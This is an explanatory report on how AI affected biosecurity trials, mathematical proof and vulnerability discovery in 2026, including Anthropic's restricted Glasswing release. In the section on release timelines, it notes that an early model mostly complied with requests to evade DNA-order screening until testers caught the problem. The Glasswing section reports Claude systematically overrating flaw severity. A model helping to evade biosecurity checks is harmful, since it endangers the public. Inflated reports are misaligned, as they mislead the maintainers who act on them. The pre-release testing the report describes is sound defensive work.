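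This does not prove that better advice would have produced many more successes. The people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in their lab work, in which case 41% is too high for the rest. SecureBio's staff have also argued publicly that biosecurity specialists rely too much on tacit knowledge. Still, the notebooks are better evidence than the list of requested materials, and they show that part of the trial's result depended on mistakes that newer models could avoid. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer made several of those mistakes and handled badly worded questions better.

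The trial also suggests that beginners can learn more than specialists assume. Over half of the participants without AI managed to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be hard without a mentor. This supports *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026), which warns against treating inexperience as a safeguard because the simplest forms of misuse need only basic skills. However, the low success rate for all three core tasks is evidence against this view.

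Active Site scheduled a follow-up trial for late 2026. After seeing the first results, forecasters expected 7% of an AI-assisted group to succeed in a repeat of the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. That would be very slow progress. Similar experts had expected AI not to match the best virologists on the VCT until after 2030.

### What the specialists contributed

The specialists forecast poorly, but they were much better at designing tests and interpreting the results. A programmer checking the trial's records could easily have accepted that 56 people had chosen correctly, since the right pieces were on their lists. The specialists knew the work well enough to check the notebooks for what the participants had actually used.

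They also know what ordinary laboratory work is like. Many tests of AI in biology use the clean charts and images that scientists select for publication, but OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* describes a newer set of 100 tasks that includes failed experiments and conflicting observations. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, reports that seven academics gave OpenAI 21 unpublished results for another test, in which the model had to predict which hypotheses the experiments would support. The answers could not have been in its training data, and OpenAI could not have written such a test without the academics.

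*LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) took 20 decisions from real laboratories' records and asked AI agents what to do next. The best agents met only about 41% of the criteria, which biologists had checked. They interpreted earlier experiments well but seldom chose the right next experiment. A one-sentence hint showed that they often had the knowledge they needed but lacked a large part of an expert's skill, which is knowing which fact matters.

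Specialists can also identify safeguards that AI companies don't control. Anyone who wants to build a virus from its genetic code needs DNA, and companies that sell it can check who is buying and what they have ordered. In the 2025 survey, the median expert thought the annual risk of a major epidemic would be 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza. That estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies made their safeguards harder to bypass and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. These are guesses about a hypothetical future, but they suggest that much of the protection could come from DNA screening, which has little to do with AI. The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* reports that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have signed an open letter asking Congress to make screening compulsory.

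Active Site's advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security advised on the trial's design, considered the risks of releasing the results and authorised publication. Two funders, including the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by AI developers, each had a seat on the board. They could comment on the design but had no authority over it.

Some questions cannot be tested directly, because making parts of a biological weapon to see whether AI helps would probably violate the Biological Weapons Convention. Researchers therefore have to use harmless substitutes and again rely on expert opinion to judge how far the results apply to real weapons.

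### Days for the tests, a year for the trial

OpenAI gave SecureBio access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026. SecureBio delivered its first findings four days later and its final report on 13 November, and OpenAI released the model on 17 November. OpenAI chose the dates, which gave the testers less than three weeks.

That was long enough to find and fix a fault. With one layer of safeguards switched off, an early version of the model refused only 2% of requests for help in getting past the checks on DNA orders, while earlier models had refused them all. SecureBio reported this, and OpenAI supplied a new version that refused every request. The full set of safeguards had blocked these requests throughout, but the fix matters because people sometimes find ways around a single layer.

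Three weeks is far too short for a trial like Active Site's. METR, which collaborated on it, says four people worked on it full-time for over a year. They had to design and test the tasks, obtain ethical approval and recruit participants before the eight weeks of laboratory work began. OpenAI released GPT-5 while participants were still doing that work. Publication took another six months, during which four new frontier models were released.

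The trial cost $1.9 million, which is small by the standards of AI development and about as much as a good benchmark. METR thinks skilled staff are harder to find than money. It proposes running large trials about twice a year, with quick tests of each new model in between. Once a team has recruited participants, adding another model costs little, so one trial could cover several models.

This is a sensible compromise, but the public will use some models for months before anyone knows how much they help a novice. METR accepts this only where a company can tighten its safeguards after release, which rules out open-weight models. For those models, the trial would have to come before release, or developers would have to rely on written tests, which are now a poor measure of practical danger.

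METR also advises companies to build safeguards before a trial shows that the safeguards are needed, because building them takes months. By that standard, the companies that added safeguards in 2025 acted reasonably, even though the trial later found only a small benefit to novices. But safety filters sometimes block legitimate questions from scientists, so this caution would be harder to defend if trials kept finding little effect and companies never relaxed a filter.

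### Experts in other fields

In a larger project, the Forecasting Research Institute asks AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public about AI in general. In the first results, from Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. Each of these famous mathematics problems carries a $1 million prize, and only one had been solved at the time. AI helped to prove another, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026.

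The event's early arrival doesn't make a 60% forecast for 2040 wrong. But anyone who thought AI might well need more than fifteen years is unlikely to have expected it to take about one. Murphy and colleagues also found that most of the panel's forecasts fell far short of the predictions of AI company leaders. Those leaders have a commercial interest in bold predictions, which is a good reason to discount them, but they were closer to the truth on this question.

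The panel's experts disagreed about as much as each was individually uncertain, so a policymaker who consulted only one or two could easily have got an unusual answer. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute began asking panellists to update their earlier forecasts, starting with AI's effect on society by 2040, according to its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Unlike a single survey, repeating a question shows how quickly experts revise their views.

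Experts have erred in both directions. They underestimated AI on the VCT and in mathematics, where a model works alone on a defined problem with a checkable answer. They overestimated it in the laboratory trial, where an inexperienced person had to use its advice to produce a physical result. Three cases are too few to establish a rule, but they are a reason to check which kind of task a forecast concerns before adjusting it up or down.

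## Mathematicians in 2026: results arriving faster than understanding

Mathematicians usually learn why a famous theorem is true while proving it. In 2026 AI systems began to solve major open problems faster than anyone could study the solutions. By November Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, had to add new theorems to his talk on the subject each time he gave it (*More podcasts, conversations, talks*, 2026). Later that month OpenAI published one of the year's largest results, a proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4.

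### The exponent of matrix multiplication

Multiplying two n-by-n matrices, or grids of numbers, by the textbook method takes about n³ multiplications, because the answer has n² entries and each needs n products. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply 2-by-2 matrices with seven products instead of eight, and applying his method repeatedly to larger matrices lowers the exponent from 3 to about 2.81. For matrices with 1,024 rows, this cuts the number of products from about 1.07 billion to 282 million, according to Xataka's *Hemos pasado 57 años buscando el 'santo grial' de las multiplicaciones*. Later researchers lowered the exponent to about 2.37. It cannot fall below 2, because a computer has to write down all n² entries, and many researchers expected the lowest possible exponent to be 2.

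OpenAI settled the question in two steps. In early October it published a method whose exponent comes arbitrarily close to 9/4 (2.25). Outside researchers have since re-proved that result, as Andreas Maier reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026). The 111-page November paper, produced by an unnamed OpenAI model, showed that no method can do better. Multiplying two n-by-n grids takes at least n^2.25/2 multiplications or divisions, not counting additions and subtractions. For grids with 1,024 rows, that is about three million, nearly three times the number of entries in the answer. Aaronson was most surprised that anyone could prove an exponent above 2 at all, according to Kasanmascheff in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication*.

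The November proof works by contradiction. It relies on a seemingly unrelated task, checking whether a list contains a repeated item. A network of simple operations can do this by sorting the list and comparing neighbours. If the exponent were below 9/4, one could compress the networks for many separate lists into a single network too small to check them all.

The result will not make computers faster, because the November paper contains no new algorithm and nobody has yet found a case where the October method is quicker in practice. For now, the result is mainly valuable for what people can learn from it.

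### What Lean checked

Confidence in the November result rests largely on Lean, a programming language in which people or AI systems write a theorem and its proof so that a computer can check every step. The Lean version is slightly narrower than the paper. It covers methods that use only addition, subtraction and multiplication, while the paper also allows division, according to the Russian technology site iXBT. Someone also has to confirm that the theorem in the code means the same as the theorem in the paper.

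Even so, this kind of checking is very useful. Another mathematician, Zhi-Wei Sun, claims that the exponent is 2, which contradicts OpenAI's result. With Lean, an outsider who has checked only the formal statement has good reason to believe OpenAI, without having to read both arguments and find the mistake.

Proofs without a Lean version are less secure. On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts at once, in 372 families of related results. A day later it withdrew three because of a sign error and revised another fourteen, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. About 42% of the main results had a Lean version at the time. The three withdrawn papers came from a group without a Lean version, as Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* points out.

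But a Lean proof can be almost useless as an explanation. Anthropic's model Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed, and the Lean code is about 17.4 million lines long. Reading one line per second for eight hours a day would take about 600 days. A Romanian news report, *Un matematician celebru este uluit de descoperirile recente făcute cu AI*, says that fully understanding the recent proofs could take years. Most of the proofs are only weeks or months old, so nobody has been able to measure how long it takes.

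### What human readers found

Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University and Ryan Williams of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology noticed a second major result in OpenAI's November paper. One step of the argument shows that any logic circuit that checks a list for repeats must grow faster than the list. Researchers had wanted such a bound for general circuits since the early 1970s, and Williams called the problem "almost a black hole", according to Fakti's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*. OpenAI had not announced this second result. Zamir said it was unclear whether anyone there had noticed it, and he found the text long and hard to follow.

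Lean has not fully checked this second result, which a separate preprint set out only on 4 December. Lean can confirm that a step is valid, but it does not identify the step that specialists have sought for fifty years. Another AI model might have spotted that step if asked, but in this case two people who knew the problem's history did.

Mathematicians use "understanding" to mean, roughly, knowing which idea makes a proof work, where else they could use it, and how it bears on older problems. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, recalls that William Thurston, who won the Fields Medal in 1982, preferred to ask how mathematicians advance human understanding rather than how they prove theorems.

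### Two declarations

Mathematicians' first large response to AI was the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026). A working group of sixteen spent eight months writing it after a conference in the Netherlands in September 2025, and it appeared on 2 June 2026. The International Mathematical Union endorsed it, and 4,445 people have signed it.

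The declaration says that credit and responsibility for a result belong to people, never to automated systems. Models often fail to cite the human work they draw on, and someone has to answer for mistakes. AI companies have not adopted this rule. OpenAI signs papers as a company and Anthropic lists Claude as the author, according to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026).

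The declaration also asks mathematicians to disclose their use of AI. Quanta reports that by late November about half of new mathematics papers disclosed AI contributions. The share that used AI is probably higher, since some authors may not disclose it.

Other parts of the declaration were soon out of date. It reflected the technology of May 2026, so it warned at length about arguments that look right but are wrong, and advised policymakers not to believe the hype. On 8 September, OpenAI announced that it had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down, after thousands of AI agents had worked on it for 88 hours. The declaration's concern about credit remained more relevant. Hours before the announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had released AI-assisted work on related equations. The Straits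 Times reported in *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* that Buckmaster accused OpenAI of copying their approach after word of it spread, and that OpenAI denied having had access to their work.

Three days later, 25 winners of the Fields Medal published a much angrier statement. Tao (2026), in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, regretted that the medallists had not had time to consult widely, as the Leiden group had. The medallists accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but argued that companies harm mathematics by using these problems as benchmarks. Famous problems have been valuable partly because solving them usually required new ideas, which other mathematicians then discussed, simplified and eventually put into textbooks. When companies rush to announce solutions, they leave no time to isolate those ideas or credit earlier work. If nobody takes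 up the ideas afterwards, the field gains little beyond knowing that the results are true.

More than 7,000 people had signed within a week. But mathematicians helped make theorems the measure of success. Collas argues that the field's economics wrongly treated the theorem as the real product long before anyone trained an AI model. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) partly concedes this. The 32 mathematicians at the October summit called for academic incentives to change and suggested changes to reviewing and hiring that departments could make immediately, though they admitted that these might mean more work for staff.

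Terence Tao is also worried about young mathematicians, who may lose years of work when a model solves their problem first. He and others want more rigorous oral defences for students, according to Bumiller in *Why one of the world's greatest mathematicians is on a 'war footing'*. Schools are considering similar oral defences for essays.

### Advice on releases, but not on speed

OpenAI began training the model behind these results on 28 August. By 21 September it had solved more than 100 long-standing problems. In *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, OpenAI acknowledged that this pace had surprised its own mathematicians. The company asked several leading mathematicians to form an advisory board. They instead set up an independent one, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), with nine unpaid members. Hairer (2026), one of the nine, wrote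 in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* that the members had signed nothing restricting what they could say in public, apart from ordinary confidentiality requirements.

The group has no power over any company's decisions. It also does not advise OpenAI on the pace of its internal mathematical research, according to Rai (2026) in *OpenAI's model solves 100+ maths problems, company forms advisory group*.

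After more than 600 mathematicians and others replied to its survey, the group published *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) on 29 September. It advised that a mathematician who fully understands an AI-generated paper should submit it to a journal and give talks about it as usual. If nobody understands the paper, the company should find and cite earlier work, rewrite the proof readably, publish the prompts and the estimated cost, and produce a Lean version where possible. The company should also report how many similar problems the model failed to solve, and help pay for people to understand the results through existing nonprofits, which would decide how to spend the money. The group added that, ideally, companies would stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders cannot use.

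OpenAI made its large release a week later and followed some of this advice. It disclosed that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems, and it promised to fund workshops and conferences, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026). The group had asked for an online repository that no AI company controlled, but OpenAI put the papers in its own. It planned to keep testing its most advanced models on mathematics, as The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reported. Mathematicians influenced how OpenAI presented its results, but they did not decide how many arrived at once or how soon more would follow.

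### More papers, more untested ideas

Most researchers notice the acceleration in the number of papers they have to sort. Monthly submissions to arXiv, the server where mathematicians and many other scientists post papers before peer review, roughly doubled in two years to 40,363 in September 2026. On 1 October arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month. In its announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026), arXiv called the limit a stopgap and said that moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope".

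Submissions rose again in October, to a record 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That is an increase of about 4%, no slower than the average monthly growth of the previous two years. One month is not enough to judge the per-author limit, since submissions might have risen further without it. But the limit cannot restrain growth that comes from many people each submitting one or two papers.

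For *AI in Science* (2026), Codreanu and colleagues from Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. The scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, and nearly half used it every day. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as AI speeds up some stages of research, the bottleneck moves to later ones such as testing.

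The hours saved are the scientists' own estimates, and people can misjudge what AI does for them, as the Turkish students did. A longer backlog can be useful, since scientists with more hypotheses can choose better ones to test. It becomes a problem if they cannot tell which ones are promising, or if reviewers have to deal with the weak ones.

### The case for faster results

A correct theorem is useful even before anyone fully understands it. Researchers can use it in their own work straight away, and those who might have spent a career trying to bring the matrix exponent down to 2 can now do something else. The economist Tyler Cowen expects AI to benefit his own field enormously, in ways that today's economists mostly cannot foresee. In *The mathematicians rebel against AI*, Cowen (2026) also disputes the medallists' claim that the people who control AI will largely determine whether it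 helps or harms mathematics, and says they offer no argument for it.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied to the medallists that standards of understanding have always changed. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), he cites the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose proof took decades and fills thousands of pages. Mathematicians accept the proof even though no individual can fully absorb it. He expects groups of mathematicians to interpret AI proofs in a similar way.

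This is a fair reply to anyone who insists that one person must understand a whole proof. But the mathematicians who classified the groups understood the parts they wrote and could answer questions about them. With some AI-generated papers, nobody can do that at first, and other mathematicians have to explain the proof even though they didn't choose the problem or when the paper would appear.

AI can do part of that work. The advisory group says that language models can easily and greatly improve the first draft of a proof, though perhaps not to the standard mathematicians expect of one another. The medallists also accept that AI could deepen mathematical understanding, but they complain that companies are using it mainly to collect solutions.

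### Fields without formal proof

Mathematicians can at least use Lean to check quickly that a result is correct, then take their time working out why. Most other experts have nothing like it. Doctors and biosecurity specialists have to run slow trials, and AI companies have often replaced the models being tested by the time the results appear.

The medallists' argument about understanding applies more to some kinds of work than to others. Patients can benefit from a drug even if nobody knows why it works, provided good trials show that it does. A judge has to give reasons that the losing side can challenge, so even a correct verdict is inadequate if nobody can explain it. Officials who restrict someone's business or benefits have much the same duty to give reasons.

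Mathematicians can also leave most proofs unread for years without hurting anyone. A school or hospital is less free to wait, because its pupils or staff may already be using an AI system it has not assessed.

The worry about training applies most widely, because many professions train beginners on work that AI can increasingly do. Mathematicians, for example, give students problems largely to build their skill. Cowen finds it disturbing that fewer economists may carry the basic ideas of their subject in their heads once they can get the answer from a machine. If that happens, governments will have fewer people who can recognise a bad economic forecast, which a proof checker cannot do.

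## Claude Mythos in 2026: giving defenders access first

A company that learns of a security flaw in its software cannot put off dealing with it, because an intruder may find the same flaw. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was very good at finding such flaws, or *vulnerabilities*, and at writing *exploits*, the code used to attack them. Anthropic did not offer the model to the public. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave access to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had anything similar.

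This was a *restricted release*, in which a developer gives a model to selected users before, or instead of, releasing it to the public. OpenAI had withheld GPT-2 mainly to allow time for study and discussion. Anthropic's partners had a more specific task, and Anthropic has published running totals for part of it, so outsiders can see roughly how much work they have done.

### The adaptation buffer

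The reasoning behind such a release resembles Helen Toner's idea of an adaptation buffer, the time between when people know a capability is coming and when it is widely available. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner argues that the best models get more expensive to train each year, but matching any fixed level of performance quickly gets cheaper. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster today may run on a gaming laptop within a couple of years. Governments might be able to track who is building the most powerful models, but they cannot expect to stop a particular capability, such as helping a novice hack a power grid, from spreading for long. Toner therefore wants them to use the buffer to prepare.

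She draws the buffer as a gap on a chart, but it can also be written as a comparison. Let F be the date of a clear forecast that a capability is coming, W the date when it becomes widely available, and D the time that defences need. Defenders are ready in time only if

W − F ≥ D.

If experts realise in January that a capability is coming and anyone can download it in September, the buffer is eight months, so a defence that takes a year to build will be four months late.

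AI developers and governments can make W later by withholding a model, blocking dangerous requests or delaying open-weight releases. Researchers can make F earlier with better tests and forecasts, such as trials that measure how much AI helps people make biological weapons. The organisations that write and run software can reduce D by hiring staff, automating repairs or approving updates faster. D varies between defenders, so a buffer that is ample for Microsoft can be far too short for a small water company.

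Estimates of W usually rely on how far the frontier is ahead of open-weight models, whose developers cannot withdraw them. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found that the best open-weight models performed as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put it at six to seven months. The research group Epoch AI puts the average lag since January at four months across AI abilities in general.

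If open-weight models lag by four to seven months, an equivalent of Mythos Preview would appear between early August and early November 2026, counting from 7 April. That is only an extrapolation, and AISI warned that its results did not show whether open models would repeat the latest jumps. Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in cyber skills, mostly the ability to write exploits, so competitors might need longer than usual to catch up. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027.

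The same jump also made F later. Anthropic had warned for some time that AI was getting better at hacking, but a defender who followed the trend would have expected this level about seven months later than it arrived. Most defenders had a clear forecast only when Anthropic announced a finished model. Anthropic was also not the only source of these capabilities. AISI recorded some of its largest jumps in cyber capability that April in two models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

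### Who chose the defenders

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations also received the model. Some of its early finds show why this was urgent. The model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. It also found a flaw in FFmpeg, which many programs use to play video, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it.

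Access changed repeatedly over the next six months.

| Date in 2026 | Who could use the model | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | About 50 organisations | Anthropic |
| 2 June | About 150 more, in over 15 countries | Anthropic, after talks with partners and the US government |
| 9 June | The public gets Fable 5, a version with cyber functions blocked; selected users get Mythos 5 | Anthropic |
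| 12 June | Nobody can use Fable 5 or Mythos 5 | Anthropic, after a US order covering foreign nationals |
| Late June | Selected US organisations regain Mythos 5 | US commerce secretary |
| 21 August | Business customers get the results of Mythos 5's code scans | Anthropic |
| 6 October | Security professionals can apply for three levels of access | Anthropic |

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says the company chose the June group by looking for organisations whose code many others rely on. It estimated that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. These are reasonable ways to protect the most people while giving access to the fewest organisations. But Anthropic applied the criteria in private, and it declined to name the new members, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos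 Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access, and outsiders could not see which ones it had turned down. In April Anthropic had suggested that an independent body might eventually be the best home for this kind of work, but in October it was still running the scheme itself.

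The US government then showed that Anthropic did not have full control over who could use its models. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that Anthropic disabled both models for all customers to be sure of complying. An order meant to keep Mythos 5 from potential attackers therefore also took it away from defenders. After two weeks of daily talks, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to chosen American organisations that defend critical systems, in a letter described in Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* (2026).

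In August Anthropic began offering more defenders Mythos 5's findings without giving them the model itself. Customers could use the model to scan their own code and get a list of suspected flaws with suggested fixes, but they could not ask it to write an exploit. A person still had to approve every fix, according to TNW's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026).

### From a suspected flaw to a fixed one

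Anthropic reported that by 22 May it and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in important software. The total doesn't show how many have been fixed, and outsiders cannot check it because Anthropic withholds the details until users have had time to install fixes.

The evidence is better for open-source software, which anyone may inspect and use, and which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic ran Mythos Preview over more than 1,000 open-source projects. When one of its models flags a possible flaw, an outside security firm tries to reproduce it and judges how serious it is. If the flaw is real, the project's maintainers receive a report and write a *patch*, or fix. Anthropic also sends maintainers some suspected flaws without this check, sometimes because they have asked to see all of them.

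The May figures below come from VPN Central's *Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview found over 10,000 serious security flaws*, and the September figures come from Garrity's (2026) *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. Anthropic (2026) published the November totals, which include flaws found by other Claude models.

| Open-source flaws | 22 May | September | 2 November |
|---|---|---|---|
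| Suspected by Claude | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | No figure | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | No figure | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 2,298 | 5,087 |
| Patched, on Anthropic's dashboard | 97 | 421 | 629 |
| Marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger | No figure | 202 | 217 |

By November, 3,225 of the 5,087 reports had gone straight to maintainers without being confirmed first, so some of the flaws they describe may not be real.

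In the 164 days between the May and November totals, Claude added 14,947 suspected flaws, about 91 a day, while the outside firms reviewed about 27 a day. Maintainers patched 532, just over three a day, and the number of reported flaws with no known patch rose from 1,499 to 4,458. A model that found flaws twice as fast would only have made this backlog longer. At that rate of patching, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear it, even if Anthropic reported nothing more.

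Anthropic gave three reasons in May for the low number of patches. Maintainers normally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and most still had time left. Anthropic had probably missed some patches, because projects do not always announce them. There were also too few people to do the work. By 20 August, the 90 days had passed for every flaw Anthropic had reported by 22 May. Even if all 629 patches recorded by November were for those flaws, they would cover only 39% of them.

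The four-year figure is still too pessimistic, because some reports need no patch. In the autumn, Anthropic discovered that many of its reports were duplicates and stopped counting the duplicates. Its published accuracy rate of 94% is also generous, because it counts a finding as correct if the flaw is real, even if someone had already reported it or the maintainer doesn't intend to fix it (Anthropic, *About this dashboard*, 2026).

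Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data transfer tool cURL, received 45 reports. He had analysed 34 by early November and found that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were real but minor, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Maintainers have to spend time checking reports even when they turn out to be false.

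Claude also tended to overrate how serious the flaws were. In the May data, it judged 6,202 of the open-source findings to be serious. Reviewers had checked 1,752 of those and confirmed 1,587 as real, but only 1,094 as serious. Anthropic had reported 530 flaws that it counted as serious, and maintainers had patched 75. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, later looked at flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude had rated 91.5% of them as serious, and the maintainers 51.3%.

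Garrity could not reconcile the dashboard's 421 patches with the 202 in the ledger. As a safeguard, the ledger includes a *hash* for each finding, a short code calculated from the full description that would change if anyone altered a word. When Anthropic later reveals the description, outsiders can use the hash to check that it has not been rewritten. Outsiders cannot use the hash to confirm that the flaw was real, however, and most descriptions were still secret in November. The security expert Bruce Schneier complained about having to trust Anthropic's data. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Epoch AI's comparison supports Anthropic on Mythos's skill at writing exploits, which is different from finding flaws.

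### Why repair was slow

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 271 flaws in a single release after testing an early version of Mythos Preview (Mozilla, *The zero-days are numbered*). Anthropic's business customers used one of Anthropic's public models to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Both groups repaired their own code with their own staff. An open-source volunteer has to fit such repairs around a job, and may be the only person who knows the code well enough to change it safely.

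A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. This was sensible because a rushed patch can break the many programs that depend on the software. But during the delay, attackers with similar tools could find the same flaws. Garrity found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. The developers of OpenSSH, a tool for logging in to remote computers, have also seen several researchers independently find flaws that AI tools had already found, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026).

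In October Anthropic released a scanner that lets maintainers request a search of their code and sort through the results themselves. This removes the queue for outside review but, as Garrity complained, moves the work to maintainers. Most of the money has gone to finding flaws, which was already the fast part of the job. In April Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million in cash to open-source organisations. In August it added a fund of another $35 million in credits. Those credits can also pay for writing patches, but as TNW pointed out, they help only projects that already have people to use them.

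A patch also protects nobody until users install it. Hackaday described a Linux flaw, reported by a researcher at Anthropic, that could let an outsider take over certain servers without logging in. The main Linux developers released a four-line fix in mid-October, but on 31 October Ubuntu and Red Hat, two widely used versions of Linux, were still working on their own fixes. Claude's demonstration attack had used a feature through which around 2.1 million servers could be reached, and somebody was already scanning the internet for them.

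Publishing a fix can even help attackers, because it shows them where the hole was. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an experiment with GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Firefox's developers publish the code for their security fixes before the finished update reaches users. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each. D therefore has to include the time users take to install an update, because attackers can now use an open-weight model against them during that time.

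The installers' workload grew sharply. Epoch AI's *Disclosure of serious cyber vulnerabilities spiked around the release of Claude Mythos* (2026) counted about 1,500 serious flaws published in June by large software companies and similar organisations, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos. Epoch AI (2026) later revised the June figure to 1,550 and also raised the earlier record, so June's total was just over three times the record. In July there were about 2,500. Some of the increase may come from more people looking for flaws, and it is partly good news, since large companies usually publish a flaw when they have a fix. But every fix is another update to test and install. In November Microsoft alone released nearly 1,100 security fixes, up from an average of about 100 a month in 2025.

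Organisations that can't install every patch can at least set priorities. Of roughly 95,000 flaws catalogued in 2026 by mid-November, the US government listed only about 200 as known to have been used in attacks. These organisations should start with patches for those flaws, although the list doesn't show which flaw attackers will use next.

### Regulators, schools and hospitals

Institutions outside the technology industry mostly had to rely on what Anthropic and its partners told them. Banks were better placed than most, because JPMorganChase was a launch partner and Mythos Preview helped one bank in the programme stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer. Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws* reports that Anthropic began letting partners share their findings more widely, including with regulators, around May. Before then, financial regulators probably could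 not count on hearing what the model had found in a bank's software.

Governments reacted at different speeds. The Dutch government raised concerns in May about the model's ability to assemble complete attacks. By June, NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had access to it, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). Later that month, leaders from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI was months away from dramatically accelerating cyber threats. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that infighting in Washington and confusion over how to measure the risk were slowing preparations. Congress has not passed a law in response.

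From 11 September, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act required organisations that support open-source projects to report flaws that attackers were actively exploiting. These organisations faced no penalties for failing to report, but the duty added work for people who were already short of time.

Schools, most hospitals and small utilities did not get early access. The June group included organisations in healthcare, power and water, but many of the new members were suppliers whose code others depend on. A district hospital would affect far fewer than 100 million people. Anthropic expected hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need the most advanced tools. Its 200 partners were at most about a thousandth of that number.

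Direct access would not have helped most of them much. A school runs software that other companies wrote, so it cannot repair a flaw even if it finds one. It needs its suppliers to fix their products, as Glasswing encouraged them to do. It then needs someone to install the updates and replace machines too old to receive them, and in many schools that person also maintains other equipment, such as projectors. For these institutions D depends on budgets and hiring, and a few extra months before an open-weight model appears may pass before the next financial year's budget begins.

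### Resilience or restriction

Glasswing addressed one part of a larger problem, which is how society can reduce the harm from an AI capability that has already spread. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), by Jamie Bernardi and colleagues, divides the possible measures into three kinds, according to where they interrupt the path from misuse to damage. Societies can *avoid* a harmful use by making it harder or less attractive, *defend* against it so that the attempt fails, or *remedy* the damage afterwards.

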